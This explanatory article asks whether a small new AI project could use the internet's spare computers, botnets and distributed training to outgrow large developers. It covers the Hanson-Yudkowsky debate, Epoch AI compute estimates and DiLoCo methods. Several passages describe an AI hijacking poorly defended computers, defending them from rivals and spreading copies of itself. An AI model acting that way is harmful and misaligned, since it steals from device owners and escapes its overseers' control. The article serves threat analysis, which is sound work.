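# Could a new AI system use the internet's computers and people to outgrow its rivals?

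## What is the question, and where does it come from?

A new AI system starts with its developer's computers and money. The internet connects it to far more computers and to billions of people. Since at least 2008, writers on the future of AI have debated whether a small project could use that connection to outgrow the large AI developers, or even the whole world economy.

The answer depends heavily on what the system starts with. Suppose a programmer runs a capable AI program on a few machines in a basement, a system of the same ability already fills a large company's data centres, and both are connected to the internet. The basement program starts with almost none of the world's computers, so if it can rent, earn or steal even a tiny fraction of the rest, it may end up with a thousand times the hardware it began with. The company's system probably can't grow a thousandfold, because that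 much hardware may not exist. But the company has money, engineers and customers, and it can also buy anything for sale online.

If a basement program has the same ability as a system that needs a data centre, its builders must have found far better methods than the company has. Anyone who doubts that this could happen will not worry much about what the program does next.

We call the basement project a newcomer, meaning a new AI system, together with any backers, that holds a tiny share of the world's resources. A large project is a developer, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that already controls a sizeable share of the world's AI computing power. The rest of the world is every person, company, state and machine outside the project under discussion.

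### A store or a rival

People who argue about this question often conflate two claims. The first is that the internet provides resources a new AI system can use, such as rentable servers and people who will do a job for pay. The second is that the internet, together with its users and institutions, is a rival the new system has to beat.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 blog exchange in which the two men emphasized different parts of the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote mostly about the resources an AI could use through the internet. He counted the "poorly defended Internet" as spare hardware for an AI able to take it, and he imagined such a system ordering custom proteins online with a turnaround of seventy-two hours. Robin Hanson, an economist, compared the new AI with the rest of the world, its rival. He argued that because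 there are about ten billion people (he rounded up), a system able to take over the world must be about ten billion times as capable as one person, and that it presumably starts out less capable than one person.

Both claims could be right. A newcomer might find plenty of computers to rent and still lose, because its rivals rent from the same companies. Or good security and a lack of credit might keep it from getting computers, and it could still win through better software. The internet's size counts for the newcomer on one claim and against it on the other, so size alone doesn't settle the question. Renting even a single server helps the newcomer but leaves another customer without it, and that customer will bid to get it back.

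### What there is to count

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations that a set of chips can do, either per second or in total over a task. A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip that can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. A chip with double that peak counts as 2 H100e, and a home graphics card with a tenth of it counts as 0.1. The unit overstates what scattered hardware can do. Ten such cards in ten houses count as 1 H100e, even though they share no memory and are connected only by household broadband.

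Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) in the training text, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token the model writes. So for a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text:

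6 × 10¹¹ operations per token × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

A thousand H100e running at peak speed would take about five weeks to do that. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so three months is a better guess. Generating a token with the trained model then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations.

A new AI system that gains more machines could use them for inference, running many copies of itself that need little communication with one another. Or it could use them to train a better successor, which requires the machines to exchange results repeatedly. Hardware that is adequate for running copies may be nearly useless for this training.

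Headroom is the factor by which a project could multiply its computing power if it obtained all the computing power within its reach. If all the world's compute is within reach and the project already holds a share *s* of it, the headroom is 1/*s*. A project with 1% of the world's compute has a headroom of 100, and a project with a hundred-millionth has a headroom of 100 million. A large headroom doesn't mean that a project will catch up with its rivals. A newcomer that grows a thousandfold, from 8 H100e to 8,000, still has only a hundredth of the compute of a large project that stayed at 800,000.

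Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is local if one project does this alone, for example if a single laboratory's system improves itself for several weeks while every other system barely improves. It is distributed if many projects advance together, for example if hundreds of firms sell AI services to each other and every improvement reaches competitors within a few months. Yudkowsky gave the distinction its own section in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. *New report*, the post that announced it, called the alternatives "one-project" and "whole economy".

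Locality is separate from speed, since a distributed takeoff could take one year and a local one ten. Yudkowsky said during the debate that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, whereas Hanson objected to the "local" part. Only the local part bears directly on whether a newcomer can outgrow everyone else, but speed matters indirectly because a slow takeoff gives rivals more time to copy or interfere.

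### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange ran on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly makes itself far more capable.

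Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for improving tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to stay closed until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he could think of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the first computer mouse to the public in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart's stated plan was to use such tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

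This is only one case, and it differs greatly from a self-improving AI because Engelbart's mouse did not improve the mind that invented it. Yudkowsky raised this objection, and his own argument depended on that kind of self-improvement. He argued that an AI that improves the algorithms it thinks with gets better at the next round of improvement, so its progress should either fizzle out or keep accelerating. He expected a jump within weeks or hours, though he also wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would serve his argument just as well.

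The internet is one way an AI might cross the threshold. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It examines the code of operating systems and routers, and takes over the poorly defended computers it finds. He noted that it might also just rent a bigger cloud. Suppose this gives it ten thousand times the computing power, but it uses that power so inefficiently that it works only ten times faster. The planned changes would then take five years. Each later improvement to its code would also run on all the new hardware, so it would help more than it would have before and might lead to further improvements. He compared this to piling up uranium, which can go critical even though each atom behaves as it did before.

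His figures are illustrations, and he said he did not think anyone could predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively. The example does establish that a system can take off by adding hardware only if the extra hardware is large relative to what it already has and its software can use it. Yudkowsky recognised this, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's list of possible trajectories includes a mind that already uses huge amounts of hardware, or that scales very poorly, and so cannot take off just by adding a hundred times as much. He thought this case less likely than the others. It is the data-centre case from the start of this section, and today's leading AI systems look much more like it than like a cluster of a thousand processors.

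Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 10%. He eventually decided that their main disagreement was about locality, meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, who mostly follow common standards and share what their systems have learned. He thought the whole sector might grow very quickly, but found it hard to see one project pulling far ahead, because it would need a series of powerful insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. His yardstick was ten billion, and a system that started level with one human would need about thirty-three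 doublings to reach it.

Yudkowsky had argued the opposite four days earlier. He thought it would be very hard for AIs of different designs to share what they had learned, so improvements would stay inside the project that made them. This was a fair description of the field in 2008, but it is much less accurate now. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters its developer has published, and build on it, and developers routinely train one model on the output of another. The leading projects still keep their best work secret, but secrecy is a weaker barrier than the technical one he had in mind, because secrets leak and employees change jobs.

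Hanson continued to criticize the same scenario over the years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version, in which the newcomer is a single AI system with a small supporting team. They start with resources "tiny on a global scale" and then find one big innovation in software architecture.

### Two later contributions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, later revised), Brian Tomasik writes that he leaned towards Yudkowsky's view until a friend pointed out that computing power is a severe limitation for human-level minds, so advances would come slowly and spread through society. He came to think a "soft" takeoff pretty likely, partly because a self-improving AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, as the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had argued. Tomasik uses "hard"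 for a takeoff that is both fast and the work of one system, and "soft" for one that is slow and spread through society.

But Tomasik thought an AI of merely human level might gain control of human infrastructure without runaway self-improvement if it could distribute copies of itself over the internet. The newcomer would then only need to run copies of itself on many borrowed machines, which is easier than using them to train a better AI. He did not estimate how many copies this would take or what hardware they would run on.

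The LessWrong post *I know when the Singularity will occur*, written when Google was worth about $300 billion, jokingly predicted that Google would build the first self-improving AI and run it between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time, when its servers are least busy. The author added a note: "Do I really believe all that? No." The post's serious argument was that anyone estimating the speed of a takeoff should first ask how much money will go into the first human-level AI. An AI designed to fill Google's servers would have little more hardware to expand into, while one written for a computer in a basement would have a great deal. The author expected large investments to dominate, as they had with the moon landings and the human genome, and so far they have.

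### Three tests

For any resource on the internet, we need to ask whether enough of it exists to be useful, whether the new AI system can use it, and whether that system gains more from it than its rivals do.

Ten thousand home computers with weak security, at 0.2 H100e each, would provide 2,000 H100e. Such computers exist, but whether a newcomer can use them depends on the job. It might be able to run separate copies on them until the owners notice, but it might hardly be able to use them to train one large model. If it can use them, a newcomer with 10 H100e would grow to 2,010. A large project with a million H100e would grow by only 0.2%, and it has strong reasons not to commit the crime of hijacking them. The newcomer would then pass all three tests and shrink the gap from 100,000 to 1 to about 500 to 1, which is an enormous relative gain but still leaves it far behind.

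If the price of cloud computing fell enough for every developer to double its hardware, a new AI system could use the extra machines, but the ratio between its hardware and its rivals' would not change.

An AI can also gain on a rival by leaving fewer resources for it. Hanson listed this among the things that make competitors unequal, because when a resource is worth much more than the effort of grabbing and defending it, whoever grabs it first pulls ahead. Yudkowsky added that an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. The advantage lasts only as long as the AI can keep the computers from both their owners and its competitors.

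## How much computing power is there, and who holds it?

By the end of 2025, companies worldwide had bought AI chips with a combined peak speed of about 20 million H100e, and had probably switched on 12 to 16 million of that. Both figures come from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI. Home computers and phones may have a similar combined peak speed, but a newcomer could use very little of it to run a large model.

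### The stock of AI chips

Nobody can count the world's AI chips directly, because chip designers don't consistently publish their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers sales from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. In the simplest case, dividing the revenue from a chip by its average price gives the number sold. The report then converts that number to H100 equivalents (H100e).

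The total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power. It includes chips that their owners have since retired, but this has a limited effect because sales have grown so fast that chips sold in the last two years make up most of the total.

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate, but the quality of the estimates varies a lot by maker. The central estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the last quarter of 2023 is about 422,000 chips (356,000 to 501,000). For AMD's MI300A in the following quarter, it is about 3,500 (1,100 to 6,400). Some of the Amazon entries have no interval, and Epoch advises readers not to take the Huawei ones too literally. If the estimate for the whole stock were off by a factor of one and a half,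 the true total could be anywhere from 13 to 30 million H100e. The real error is probably smaller, because Nvidia supplies over 60% of the total and is the best documented maker, and errors for separate chips partly cancel.

A sold chip may then spend months in a server factory, a warehouse or a half-finished data centre. Epoch doesn't know the average delay, so it estimates the chips in operation from an earlier sales total. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure is 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. That favours the higher figure, though Nvidia may record a sale well before a cloud company receives the server.

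Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that using one delay for every chip can also mislead. The world's stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million. If every chip waited a year before starting work, 6.7 million would be in operation at the end of 2025. But if only two-thirds of chips waited a year and the rest started at once, the correct figure would be a third of 20 million plus two-thirds of 6.7 million, or about 11 million.

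Growth figures from autumn 2026 allow a rough projection beyond the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Companies bought about 13 million H100e in 2025, so at that rate they would buy 33 million in 2026, raising the total from 20 million to about 53 million. Epoch also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to 52 million. The results are close, but both rest on the same sales data. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of everything sold before that year. The end of 2025 is still the best date for comparing companies, because Epoch has estimates for both the total and the main users.

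### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

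OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. Chips can therefore change users without changing owners. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX-owned data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. Until then, SpaceX's own AI developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had been using it.

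The ownership estimates leave out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips passing through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, which is under 1% of the world's stock. Smugglers may also have used other routes.

The most detailed figures on who uses computing power come from Epoch, which published them in September 2026. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling, Epoch estimates that this capacity equals 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

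The estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100e (0.84 to 1.72 million) and rests on weaker evidence. It relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, which is not a neutral source on a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. On the other hand, a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

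For Google DeepMind, Epoch starts with everything Google owned and multiplies by the share in operation and by DeepMind's share of that:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch says the last factor involves significant guesswork, and the interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million. Google rents out much of its computing power and also uses some for search and advertising. A similar calculation, which allows for the chips Meta needs to choose the posts and adverts people see, gives Meta Superintelligence Labs about 1.0 million. SpaceXAI had about 0.6 million.

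The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million operating if installation takes one quarter. If it takes two, the same estimates come to 51% of 12 million, but the longer delay also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. At the low ends of Epoch's ranges, with 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's in operation, the five had about 5.7 million, or 47%. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch leaves out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter and the five's share to about half. Epoch states that the five probably had less than half, which is probably right, but not by a wide margin if installation is slow.

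Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover Chinese developers, but adding them is unlikely to change the ranking much. All of China has 2 million H100e, or 10 per cent of the 20 million total. To match Meta's laboratory, a single Chinese developer would need about half of China's capacity or a lot of rented capacity abroad.

Everyone else used the remaining 6 to 10 million H100e, including smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models for customers, and Google and Meta for their advertising and recommendation systems. Nearly all of these chips were already in use. If OpenAI had obtained every operating chip in the world, its headroom would have been 16 million divided by 1.74 million, or about 9. A newcomer with 8 H100e would have had a headroom of 2 million, but would have had to outbid or displace the same users.

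### Computers in homes and pockets

No one publishes an H100e total for consumer hardware, but we can estimate one roughly from just the number of devices and their average speed. The inputs below are assumptions, given as plausible round numbers.

If people buy 35 million gaming graphics cards a year and keep them for about six years, roughly 200 million are in working order. A recent mid-range card can do about 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.05 H100e. The fastest cards do several times that and the oldest do far less, so 0.05 can serve as the average.

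200 million cards × 0.05 H100e = 10 million H100e

Suppose there are also a billion personal computers without such a card, averaging 5 trillion operations per second:

1 billion computers × 0.0025 H100e = 2.5 million H100e

The newest phones have AI circuits that do 35 trillion operations per second or more, but most phones in use are older or cheaper. For five billion smartphones averaging 4 trillion:

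5 billion phones × 0.002 H100e = 10 million H100e

The sum is 22.5 million H100e, somewhat more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Any of the inputs could be off by a factor of two, so the total could easily be 10 million or 50 million. The data-centre stock is also growing much faster. If it reaches 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, the devices in people's homes and pockets will make up well under half of the combined total.

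Peak speed overstates what this hardware could do for an AI system, partly because each device has little memory. A typical gaming card has about 8 gigabytes, enough for a model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters and would need about 84 such cards, or nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Home cards have more total memory per unit of speed than H100s, but that memory is split into small pieces connected by home broadband, which typically uploads only about 60 megabits per second. The problem is worse for phones.

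Peak speed is an incomplete measure even for comparing data-centre chips. When Epoch AI took memory and the connections between chips into account, it found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit speed had grown only 2.6-fold.

The cards also use more electricity for the same computing power. A 200-watt card worth 0.05 H100e uses 4 kilowatts per H100e, not counting the rest of the computer, while OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e (1,950 megawatts divided by 1.74 million). Running all 200 million cards at full load would take 40 gigawatts, about twice the 20.4-gigawatt capacity of the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. Each owner would pay for nearly 5 extra kilowatt-hours a day, but would probably notice the fan running before seeing a higher electricity bill.

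Most of these devices are also off, or running on battery, for much of the day. Suppose gaming computers are on for four hours a day, other computers are on for eight, and phones are on a charger for eight. The daily averages are then:

10 million × 4/24 + 2.5 million × 8/24 + 10 million × 8/24 ≈ 5.8 million H100e

This estimate is still generous, because phones overheat and slow down when they run at full speed for long, and people who turn on a gaming computer usually need its graphics card for a game. If a newcomer could get 1% of what remains, it would have about 58,000 H100e. A project that started with 8 H100e would then have more than 7,000 times as much computing power, but still only about 3% of what OpenAI had.

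### How much is idle

The large AI data centres that Epoch tracks typically draw an average of 60 to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. If the unused 20 to 40% came entirely from idle chips, 3.2 to 6.4 million of the 16 million H100e in operation would be idle at any moment. This range is an upper bound, because some of the shortfall comes from equipment under repair, and a chip waiting for data draws less power even though its customer still needs it.

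Power figures also don't show whether an idle chip is unwanted or reserved for a customer who will need it in an hour. Epoch's estimates of what each developer "uses" include idle chips, because they measure the capacity available to it. If OpenAI's fleet was idle at the same rate, between 350,000 and 700,000 H100e of it was unused at a given moment, and OpenAI had first claim on that capacity. A newcomer would have to find capacity that the owner could spare and the current customer wouldn't miss. Epoch AI also described the supply of AI computing power as tight in the first half of 2026, so there was probably less spare capacity then than a year earlier.

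At the end of 2025, companies had 4 to 8 million H100e that they had bought but not yet switched on, so nobody could reach that hardware over the internet.

### What pooled networks have gathered

Past attempts to pool scattered computers are a better guide to how much computing power is obtainable than any calculation from the number of devices. The largest volunteer project is Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move to help find drugs. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), its network peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time.

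Dividing that by the H100's peak 8-bit speed gives only about 1,200 H100e, but this understates Folding@home's capacity because its simulations need longer numbers, mostly of 32 bits. An H100 does only about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so by that measure the network equalled about 36,000 H100s. Either way, the most successful appeal for volunteers so far produced a small fraction of 1% of the theoretical capacity of today's home hardware. Home hardware was slower when the network peaked in 2020, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

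Volunteers for AI training have gathered less computing power. The largest active network that Epoch found at the end of 2025, Covenant AI's Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If its chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, as Epoch assumes for a large data centre, the network had about 1,500 H100e.

Bitcoin gathered far more equipment. Its miners run machines that guess numbers, or "hashes", and they earn new coins when a guess succeeds. Epoch takes the costs of one mining company, IREN, for equipment that makes 10¹⁸ guesses per second: about $19 million for the machines and $11 million for 15 megawatts of buildings and power supply. The whole network made about 943 times as many guesses, so it would cost:

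943 × $30 million ≈ $28 billion

Epoch rounds this to $30 billion. The figure is a replacement cost at one company's prices, and miners have paid a wide range of prices. The mining machines can do only one calculation, which makes them useless for AI, so they count as zero H100e. The buildings and power supplies, worth about $10 billion on the same figures, might be reusable. Epoch estimates that the full $30 billion, if spent on AI equipment, could build roughly one gigawatt-scale data centre. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that data centre would hold about 0.9 million H100e, or half of OpenAI's fleet.

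Folding@home's volunteers donated time on computers they already owned. Bitcoin's miners expected to make money, which is probably why they bought billions of dollars' worth of new machines.

A botnet is a network of devices that someone controls without the owners' permission. Mirai had about 600,000 devices at its peak in 2016, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. Cameras and routers are almost useless for AI. In 2025, Google estimated that BadBox 2.0, made up of television boxes and similar Android devices, had more than 10 million. In 2024, the US Justice Department linked more than 19 million internet addresses to the botnet 911 S5, but the botnet had collected them over several years, which means far fewer were available at any one time. Even if all 19 million had been ordinary personal computers, switched on together and running at full speed, they would have provided about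 48,000 H100e of computing power.

### The amounts side by side

The rows below overlap, so they can't simply be added up. All company figures are for the end of 2025.

| What | Amount | In H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | – | 20 million | Epoch AI |
| AI chips in operation | – | 12–16 million | Epoch AI; depends on installation time |
| Owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% of the total | about 14 million | Epoch AI |
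| Used by OpenAI | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million | Epoch AI |
| Used by Google DeepMind | – | 1.58 million | Epoch AI; much guesswork |
| Used by Anthropic | about 1.4 gigawatts | 1.19 million | Epoch AI |
| Used by Meta Superintelligence Labs | – | 1.0 million | Epoch AI; much guesswork |
| Used by SpaceXAI | – | 0.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Idle in data centres | 20–40% of power capacity | at most 3–6 million | Epoch AI's power figures, applied to 16 million |
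| Gaming graphics cards | 200 million | 10 million on paper | Assumed number and speed |
| Other personal computers | 1 billion | 2.5 million on paper | Assumed number and speed |
| Smartphones | 5 billion | 10 million on paper | Assumed number and speed |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second | no fair conversion (1,200 to 36,000 H100s) | Epoch AI; depends on the length of the numbers |
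| Templar | 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second | about 1,500 | Epoch AI, assuming 30% of peak speed |
| Bitcoin | $30 billion of equipment | none | Epoch AI; the machines can't run AI |
| Mirai botnet | 600,000 devices | close to none | Peak size, 2016 |
| BadBox 2.0 botnet | over 10 million devices | no fair conversion | Google, 2025 |
| 911 S5 botnet | over 19 million internet addresses | far below 48,000 | US Justice Department, 2024 |

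## Can scattered computers be made to work as one AI system?

Scattered computers can run many copies of a small model about as well as a data centre, and can run a single large model, but only slowly. Training a large model on them is much harder. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that made it far more practical, and several small companies have since trained models with billions of parameters over the internet.

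### Running a finished model

A model that fits on one computer can run on many scattered computers with little network traffic. Suppose a newcomer uses 10,000 computers to process documents, each running its own copy of an 8-billion-parameter model. It sends each computer the model once, which takes about 8 gigabytes. After that, only the documents and answers travel over the network. A thousand words of text is about 6 kilobytes, which a home connection with a 60-megabit upload speed can send in about a millisecond. If a computer drops out, another can redo its document. Because the copies work independently, 10,000 computers can process roughly 10,000 times as many documents as one.

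But each copy is only as capable as a model that fits on a home graphics card. To run a larger model, the newcomer has to split it across several cards. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Home cards top out at around 24 gigabytes or a little more, so holding the model would take at least 28 cards of 24 gigabytes each. That leaves one gigabyte for everything else, including the model's record of the conversation so far, so a real system would need more cards.

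A model's layers work in sequence. The first card computes the first few layers and sends the result to the second card, and so on down the chain. The result for one token is a list of several thousand numbers, about 16 kilobytes, so uploading it takes only 2 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from the distance between homes. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one card to the next, and the last card sends the finished token back to the first, then:

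28 hops × 50 milliseconds = 1.4 seconds per token

The model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and adding cards would only add network hops. A 1,000-token answer would take 23 minutes, and a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need 19 hours.

Shorter hops would speed up generation. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a median network latency of 28 milliseconds among contributors to a training run, though the run excluded anyone above 80. At 28 milliseconds per hop, a token would take 0.8 seconds. BigScience's *Petals* is a volunteer system that splits models in this way. Its developers say it generates up to 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 4 with a 180-billion-parameter one. At 4 tokens a second, each token takes 250 milliseconds, which allows at most five hops of 50 milliseconds. The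 best speeds therefore probably came from a few machines with a lot of memory, or from machines close together.

A chain that is slow for one conversation can still handle many at once. Each card works on a given token for a few milliseconds and can spend the rest of the 1.4 seconds on tokens from other conversations. With 200 conversations in progress, and enough memory to keep track of them, 28 cards would together produce about 140 tokens a second.

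The chain also breaks if any card goes offline. If each of 28 home computers is available 95% of the time, all 28 are available at once only 24% of the time (0.95²⁸), so the newcomer would need spares for every position.

A newcomer could therefore use home computers to answer a million emails, but not to run one large model quickly. A rival running the same model in a data centre, where messages between machines take a few microseconds, would finish each task far sooner.

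### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

The usual way to train on several machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, which is the text used for one update. Each machine computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The machines average their gradients, all make the same update, and go on to the next batch.

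Epoch AI worked out how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3 over connections of 60 megabits per second. With 14.8 trillion tokens of text in batches of 63 million, the model needs about 235,000 updates. For each one, a machine has to send and receive 671 billion numbers of 32 bits:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

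This counts only the time spent sending data. If the machines had to finish each exchange within ten minutes, the largest model they could train would have about 600 million parameters.

Even with faster broadband, an ordinary home computer would have too little memory to help train a large model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because each machine stores the gradient and some running averages as well as the parameter itself. A home graphics card with 8 gigabytes could therefore train a model of half a billion parameters at most, while training a full copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take almost 11 terabytes.

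### Exchanging updates less often

The 2023 method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Arthur Douillard and colleagues designed it for clusters of chips that are fast internally but have slow connections to each other. One round goes as follows:

1. Every cluster starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each cluster trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the text. Cluster *m* ends with parameters θₘ.
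3. Each cluster computes how far it has moved: Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The clusters average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / *M*, where *M* is the number of clusters.
5. In an "outer step", they treat Δ as if it were a gradient and use it to update θ. Every cluster then starts the next round from the result.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and one cluster moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.94, the differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the plain average of the two results. DiLoCo's outer step also has momentum, so if earlier rounds lowered the parameter too, it drops somewhat further, perhaps to 0.90. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that Douillard's team got much better models with momentum than with plain averaging.

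The clusters exchange data once every *H* steps instead of at every step, so the traffic falls by a factor of *H*. The original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. An *H* of 500 would cut Epoch's figure of 5,000 years to about ten.

The clusters drift apart while they train alone, and averaging two models that have each read half the text gives a slightly worse model than training one on all of it. The loss grows with the number of clusters. From a 2025 study by Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI concluded that going from one cluster to eight is like having 1.5 times less computing power for training. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, a run with 10,000 separate machines would need about six times as much computation as a centralised one:

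1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) = 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

This extrapolates more than a thousandfold, from eight clusters to 10,000 homes, so it is only a guess. At eight clusters, the loss may be smaller than 1.5 for larger models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared a newer version of DiLoCo with ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and found no clear difference in benchmark scores, though benchmarks can miss a small loss.

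Developers can also make each exchange smaller. Sending each number with 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic by a factor of 4, and using 4 bits cuts it by 8. Another method is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each one took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position:

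Full block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, or 146 times less

Each machine keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's update, so a small change that persists will eventually grow large enough to be sent.

Finally, clusters can keep training while the data travels. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them in rotation, so the connection carries a steady flow instead of a burst every few hundred steps. Each cluster applies the incoming average a few steps late, but a short delay hardly affects the model's quality.

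In principle these savings multiply. With 500 local steps, 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of them sent, the traffic falls by a factor of 500 × 8 × 4 = 16,000, and the 5,000 years become about four months. This estimate ignores the bits that mark each number's position. It also assumes that the methods still work well together at this scale and that every participant has 11 terabytes of fast memory.

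### What low-communication runs have achieved

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Training ran on up to 14 clusters with a total of 112 H100s. The clusters trained separately for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates, so the chips were computing about 82% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation to train. That suggests DiLoCo itself did little to reduce the model's capability.

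Covenant-72B was a much larger run, in which Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips more than twice as fast as the H100, could join. Memory probably explains the requirement, because training 72 billion parameters at 16 bytes each takes 1.15 terabytes and eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, using small professional clusters rather than home computers.

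If each of the 17 participants brought only the minimum of eight B200s, they had 136 chips in total, or about 300 H100e. Epoch's estimate of the same network's speed in December 2025 implied about 1,500 H100e. Some participants brought more than the minimum, but probably not five times as much on average, so 1,500 looks too high for this run.

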